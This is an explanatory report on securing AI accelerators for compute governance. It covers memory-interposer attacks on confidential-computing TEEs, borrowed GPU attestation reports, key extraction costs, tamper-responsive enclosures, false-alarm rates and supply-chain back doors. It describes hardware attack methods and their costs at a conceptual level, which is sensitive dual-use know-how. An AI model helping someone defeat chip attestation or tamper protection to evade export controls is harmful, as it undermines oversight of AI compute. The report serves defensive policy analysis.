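The memory weakness will probably last for years. Chuang and colleagues say Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption in current processors. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fuller protection would involve "significant trade-offs" in cost. Sakurai (2026) concludes in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic as of 2026.

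Better protection is possible in smaller systems. ServeTheHome's *AMD Versal Premium Gen2 at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a programmable chip whose memory encryption uses counters to block the replay of old data. AMD offers some versions with the memory inside the package, where it is harder to reach, and its threat model includes attackers who tap connections or swap accelerator cards. The same protection may not be practical for a server with terabytes of memory.

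### What remains of GPU attestation

The memory attacks also affect Nvidia's accelerators, because their confidential computing relies on a TEE in the server's main processor. Nvidia aims to stop interposers on server memory from leaking data, but Nertney and Mandakolathur leave protecting that memory to Intel and AMD, whose guarantees exclude such attacks.

Chuang and colleagues ran the work without any TEE protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation by using a valid report from a GPU in another computer. Goodin explains that Nvidia's reports were not bound to a particular virtual machine, so the attackers could "borrow" one without owning a GPU. Nvidia replied that physical controls, in addition to protections such as TDX, reduce the risk, but in Johor the operator is in charge of those physical controls.

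The attack did not extract a GPU's own private key, so if accelerator 4,117 signs the regulator's nonce, the signature is still good evidence that this chip answered, and the timed location check can still work. But the regulator can no longer rely on evidence from the main processor about which driver was running, which program the customer loaded, or which GPU did the work. These particular attacks also could not reach a licence checker inside the accelerator. The H100's own memory is inside its package, so an attacker would have to open the package to tap it.

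Cloud customers have a workaround, but it does not help the regulator. Chuang and colleagues recommend verifying that a server is in a secure location, or accepting only processors known to be in one. Sakurai proposes that the organisation managing a machine sign a certificate for the processor's unique identifier, which adds only about five milliseconds to verification. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work similarly. These measures exclude attackers who are not in the building, but in Johor the regulator is worried about the same organisation that would sign the certificate.

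### One chip or every chip

Ledger Donjon's attack used $250,000 of equipment, which would cost only $25 per chip if spread over 10,000 chips. The damage and labour would matter much more. If a comparable attack on an accelerator ruined one chip in five, and each chip was worth $25,000, the owner would lose $6,250 for every chip unlocked. If each attempt took a skilled team a day, ten teams would need about four years to attempt all 10,000 chips.

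| What the attacker obtains | How far it reaches | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's private key | That chip, and imitations of it | Remove the chip from the registry |
| One server's attestation key | Any number of false servers, unless the regulator lists each processor | Revoke the key, although the weakness remains |
| A software flaw in the server's TEE | Every server with that flaw | An update, if one is possible and the owner installs it |
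| A flaw in permanent boot code | Every chip of that model | None for chips already sold |
| A back door in the design | Every chip made from it | Usually replacement |

With the key that Chuang and colleagues extracted, an attacker could sign false reports on any computer. But Sakurai notes that the manufacturer's certificate ties such a key to the identifier of the processor it came from. If the regulator accepts only processors listed in a registry and investigates duplicates, the attacker can use the key to imitate only one of them, and has to extract another key to imitate another processor. A registry doesn't limit a shared software flaw in this way, because the attacker can use the flaw on every listed machine.

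### Seals, meshes and erased keys

The simplest physical defence is to make tampering visible. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting methods from nuclear monitoring, such as seals and continuous video. Data centres typically have cameras already. Attackers could apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they would struggle to do this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. Somebody also has to inspect the seals, although a random sample would be enough to expose large-scale tampering if the damage was visible.

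Once a chip has reached Shenzhen, a broken seal only confirms the regulator's suspicions. Petrie and Aarne therefore call for tamper response against an owner who attacks openly, so that the enclosure permanently disables the accelerator when it detects an intrusion.

The walls of a responsive enclosure might contain a fine conductive mesh. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, and a sensor can trigger a response within milliseconds. Security modules for banks usually respond by erasing their keys, which protects the bank because a thief wants the keys. This is not enough for the Johor chips, because an accelerator without an identity key cannot sign a report but may still be able to train a model. The response has to disable the accelerator permanently or erase something it cannot work without.

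The sensors also need power when the server is off, including while it is being shipped, so they probably need a battery. If a flat battery left the chip unprotected, a smuggler could wait for the battery to run out. If it disabled the chip instead, a delayed shipment could destroy an honest buyer's hardware.

An enclosure based on a physical unclonable function needs no battery. The chip measures the enclosure's mesh at start-up and derives a secret key from it. Opening the enclosure alters the mesh, so the chip can no longer produce the key. But deriving the key might take seconds, which is too slow to interrupt some attacks, so Petrie and Aarne suggest adding active sensors.

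This kind of enclosure has another weakness. To stop an opened chip from working, the maker has to encrypt something essential with the key, such as the firmware. An attacker who gets one unencrypted copy may then be able to use it on every opened chip, though they would still have to open each enclosure. Petrie and Aarne warn that one rogue employee could leak such a copy.

Sensors inside the chip could protect it without a complete enclosure. In *BackMon*, Mosavirik and Tajik (2024) had a programmable AMD chip measure its own electrical impedance, and detected the tampering needed to expose the back of the silicon. They repeated the experiments at different temperatures, which matters because heat also affects impedance. AMD now seems to be moving in this direction. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that the company is building backside protection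 into the silicon. Neither source shows how well the method would work on a large accelerator whose temperature changes with every job.

Designers can also spread the checks across the chip, as in Petrie's off-switches, so that an attacker who gets through the enclosure still has to defeat many circuits.

### Why an accelerator is hard to enclose

Bank cards and payment modules are small, use little power and exchange short messages. An H100 can draw 700 watts, nearly all of which becomes heat, while a standard expansion slot supplies at most 75 watts to a card such as a security module. The H100's heat has to leave through the surfaces the enclosure is supposed to protect. Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that works with both air and liquid cooling and adds little thermal resistance, and they say existing designs would need modification.

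The accelerator also needs very fast connections, and every cable passing through the wall is a possible way in. Either the wall has to surround the connection or the chips have to encrypt the data sent over it. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the unencrypted NVLink traffic on Hopper servers. It adds that equipment for reading Nvidia's proprietary connection may be hard to obtain, which would deter a careless reseller more than a state.

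The maker can put the wall in several places:

| Boundary | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | Small area to protect, and other parts remain easy to replace | Data has to leave encrypted, and tools may reach the chip's surface |
| One board or server tray | Covers the parts around the chip | Cables and cooling have to pass through the wall |
| A whole rack | Protects the links inside it without encryption | One repair or false alarm can affect 72 chips |

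A boundary around each chip seems best for the Johor sale, because technicians could replace fans, cables and power supplies without opening it. Petrie and Aarne think a larger enclosure might still be necessary to keep tools away from the chip's surface. In that case, the regulator would have to supervise repairs or certify the technicians, and somebody would have to install a new seal or key afterwards. Alternatively, the operator could leave failed parts inside and continue with fewer chips.

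The enclosure also has to be cheap enough to use. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers might accept cost increases of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with strong political support. For a $25,000 accelerator, that is $250–500, $1,250 and $5,000. A company selling a few security modules to a bank can spend a much larger share of the price on protection.

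### False alarms among 10,000 chips

Legitimate repairs have already caused false alarms on accelerators. According to an NVIDIA advisory, the company permanently switches off faulty memory channels on some Hopper GPUs so that customers can keep using them. This changed the measurements in the chips' attestation reports, and GPUs with older drivers failed the check. A new driver fixed the problem, but it would have come too late if a failed measurement had permanently disabled the chip.

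Nobody yet runs thousands of accelerators in tamper-responsive enclosures, so the rates in this example are assumptions. Suppose a smuggling firm attacks five of the 10,000 chips each year to practise, the sensors detect every attack, and each alarm destroys a $25,000 chip:

| False alarms per chip per year | Honest chips destroyed per year | Cost | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
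| 1% | 100 | $2.5 million | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | $250,000 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 1 | $25,000 | 83% |

Even if a sensor caused no false alarm on 99% of chips in a year, 95% of the alarms would be false. The regulator could not treat an alarm as proof of a violation, and the operator would have a strong argument against the whole scheme.

Larger enclosures make the losses less predictable. With 139 racks and a 1% annual false-alarm rate per rack, the operator would have about 1.4 false alarms a year, each destroying 72 chips. The average loss would still be about 100 chips a year, but one alarm could stop a large training run. A rack also has more doors, cables and moving parts than a chip, so its false-alarm rate would probably be higher.

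A second sensor could make false alarms much less likely to damage a chip permanently. An alarm from one sensor might only suspend the chip until an inspection, while alarms from both within a day would destroy it. If each sensor had an independent false-alarm rate of 1% a year, false alarms would destroy a chip somewhere in the data centre about once every 180 years. Single false alarms would suspend about 200 chips a year. At two weeks each and $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $134,000 a year.

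But the sensors would not be fully independent. A cooling failure or a technician dropping a server might trigger both. An attacker might need to defeat only one sensor to avoid the permanent response, and could then keep working on the suspended chip. Before choosing such a rule, the regulator would need data on heat, vibration and repairs in ordinary data centres, as well as results from attempted attacks.

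### Trust in designers and factories

An enclosure protects a chip only after it is closed, so it cannot help if an employee has already added a back door or a supplier has already replaced a component. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention that an attacker could install an interposer during shipping or set-up. Retrofitted enclosures carry a similar risk, because someone could divert or alter the accelerators before the enclosures are added.

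The parties in Johor would worry about different back doors. The regulator would need to know that nobody has weakened the licence check, while the operator and the Malaysian government would need to know that the chip contains no secret surveillance or off-switch. None of them can easily check Nvidia's current design, which Gu and colleagues describe as proprietary and highly complex.

Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to reduce the trust required in the designers and manufacturers of the guarantee processor:

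- Publish the design, then compare it with physical scans of randomly selected chips.
- Use programmable chips, whose regular structure may be easier to inspect. Different but equivalent configurations would also make many hidden modifications impractical.
- Install processors from several manufacturers, run the same checks on each, and act on the majority result. This may give a compromised processor more opportunity to sabotage the accelerator.

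Scans work best against a back door in every chip, because scanning one chip could reveal it if the inspectors recognised it. If an attacker had altered only 100 of the 10,000 chips, inspectors would have to scan about 300, as in the search for diverted chips. A detailed scan usually destroys the chip, so this would mean losing $7.5 million worth of chips, or 3% of the consignment. Selective tampering is therefore much harder to find, but it gives the attacker far fewer compromised chips.

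*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the 2025 study that proposes six layers of verification, identifies untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security challenges for features built into AI chips. It lists several unfinished hardware tasks:

- Develop a way to check whether a scan of a chip matches its published design.
- Create thoroughly vetted, open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and protection against tampering.
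- Get those designs into leading AI chips.
- Build suitable tamper-proof server enclosures.
- Build or identify trustworthy network taps and sensors, with small computing clusters that both sides can secure for analysing the data.

The study also calls for pilot programmes and adversarial testing by companies, intelligence agencies or participants in a contest run by the US standards agency, NIST. It identifies plausible ways to address each problem, but concludes that the on-chip and off-chip systems will probably remain vulnerable without substantial progress. This is more cautious than the claim by Sastry et al. that existing cryptography could support remote enforcement. Most of the unfinished work is in hardware, manufacturing and testing, not in signatures or encryption.

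### Certification and open testing

The closest existing certification is FIPS 140-3, a US standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) summarises its four levels of physical security:

| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering, and materials that hide the internal parts |
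| 3 | A strong enclosure that detects the opening of doors or covers and erases unprotected keys |
| 4 | Detection across the entire enclosure, and protection against induced faults |

According to Petrie and Aarne, four devices from IBM and Private Machines that were on sale in April 2025 had level 4 certification. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. This suggests that strong enclosures are possible for small modules, but it does not show that they could withstand an attack by a state.

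A FIPS certificate would also not show whether an accelerator stops when its licence expires, which is the main question for Johor, because it concerns the protection of keys. Certifying a chip would not cover the whole server either. AMD notes that the company that builds the device around its chip is responsible for the coatings and enclosure. A regulator would need a new certification for the complete system, including what happens after tampering.

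Open testing can supply evidence that a checklist cannot. Raspberry Pi invited researchers to attack the RP2350 between August and December 2024, then addressed several findings in a revised chip. Ledger Donjon broke that revision in September 2026. The contest was still useful because it led to repairs, and the public gained a realistic estimate of what one remaining attack cost. But one contest is not enough to call a chip secure.

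Accelerator makers may resist this approach. Petrie and Aarne say that designers of physical defences commonly keep them secret because attackers have the advantage in hardware security. Independent laboratories could test the defences confidentially and publish only how much access, time and money they needed, how many chips they ruined, and whether breaking one chip made the next easier to break. That last result would be the most useful for the Johor licence. A failed attack would be weaker evidence than a successful one, especially if the testers had only a few chips or a small budget.

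### Matching the defences to the adversaries

The regulator does not need the strongest enclosure for every buyer. These ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, and tests on complete accelerators could change them:

| Defence | Careless reseller | Smuggling firm | State with a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals, cameras and inspections | Usually enough | Useful until the chips leave | Useful if the state allows access and wants to appear compliant |
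| Unique keys and a registry | Strong | Limits what one stolen key is worth | Limits copying, but not flaws shared by every chip |
| Enclosure based on a physical unclonable function | More than necessary | Good, unless essential firmware leaks | Weak by itself |
| Mesh that disables the chip | More than necessary | Potentially strong | Uncertain |
| Sensors inside the chip | More than necessary | Makes opening the package riskier | Uncertain |
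| Checks spread across the chip | More than necessary | Strong if each chip needs separate work | Possibly strong, unless the checks share a flaw |
| Open designs and random scans | Little effect | Helps find replaced parts | Important against back doors |

No defence in the table reliably stops a state that finds a flaw shared by every chip. The regulator would also need access for inspectors, independent tests of the design, and a way to replace the chips if the protection failed.
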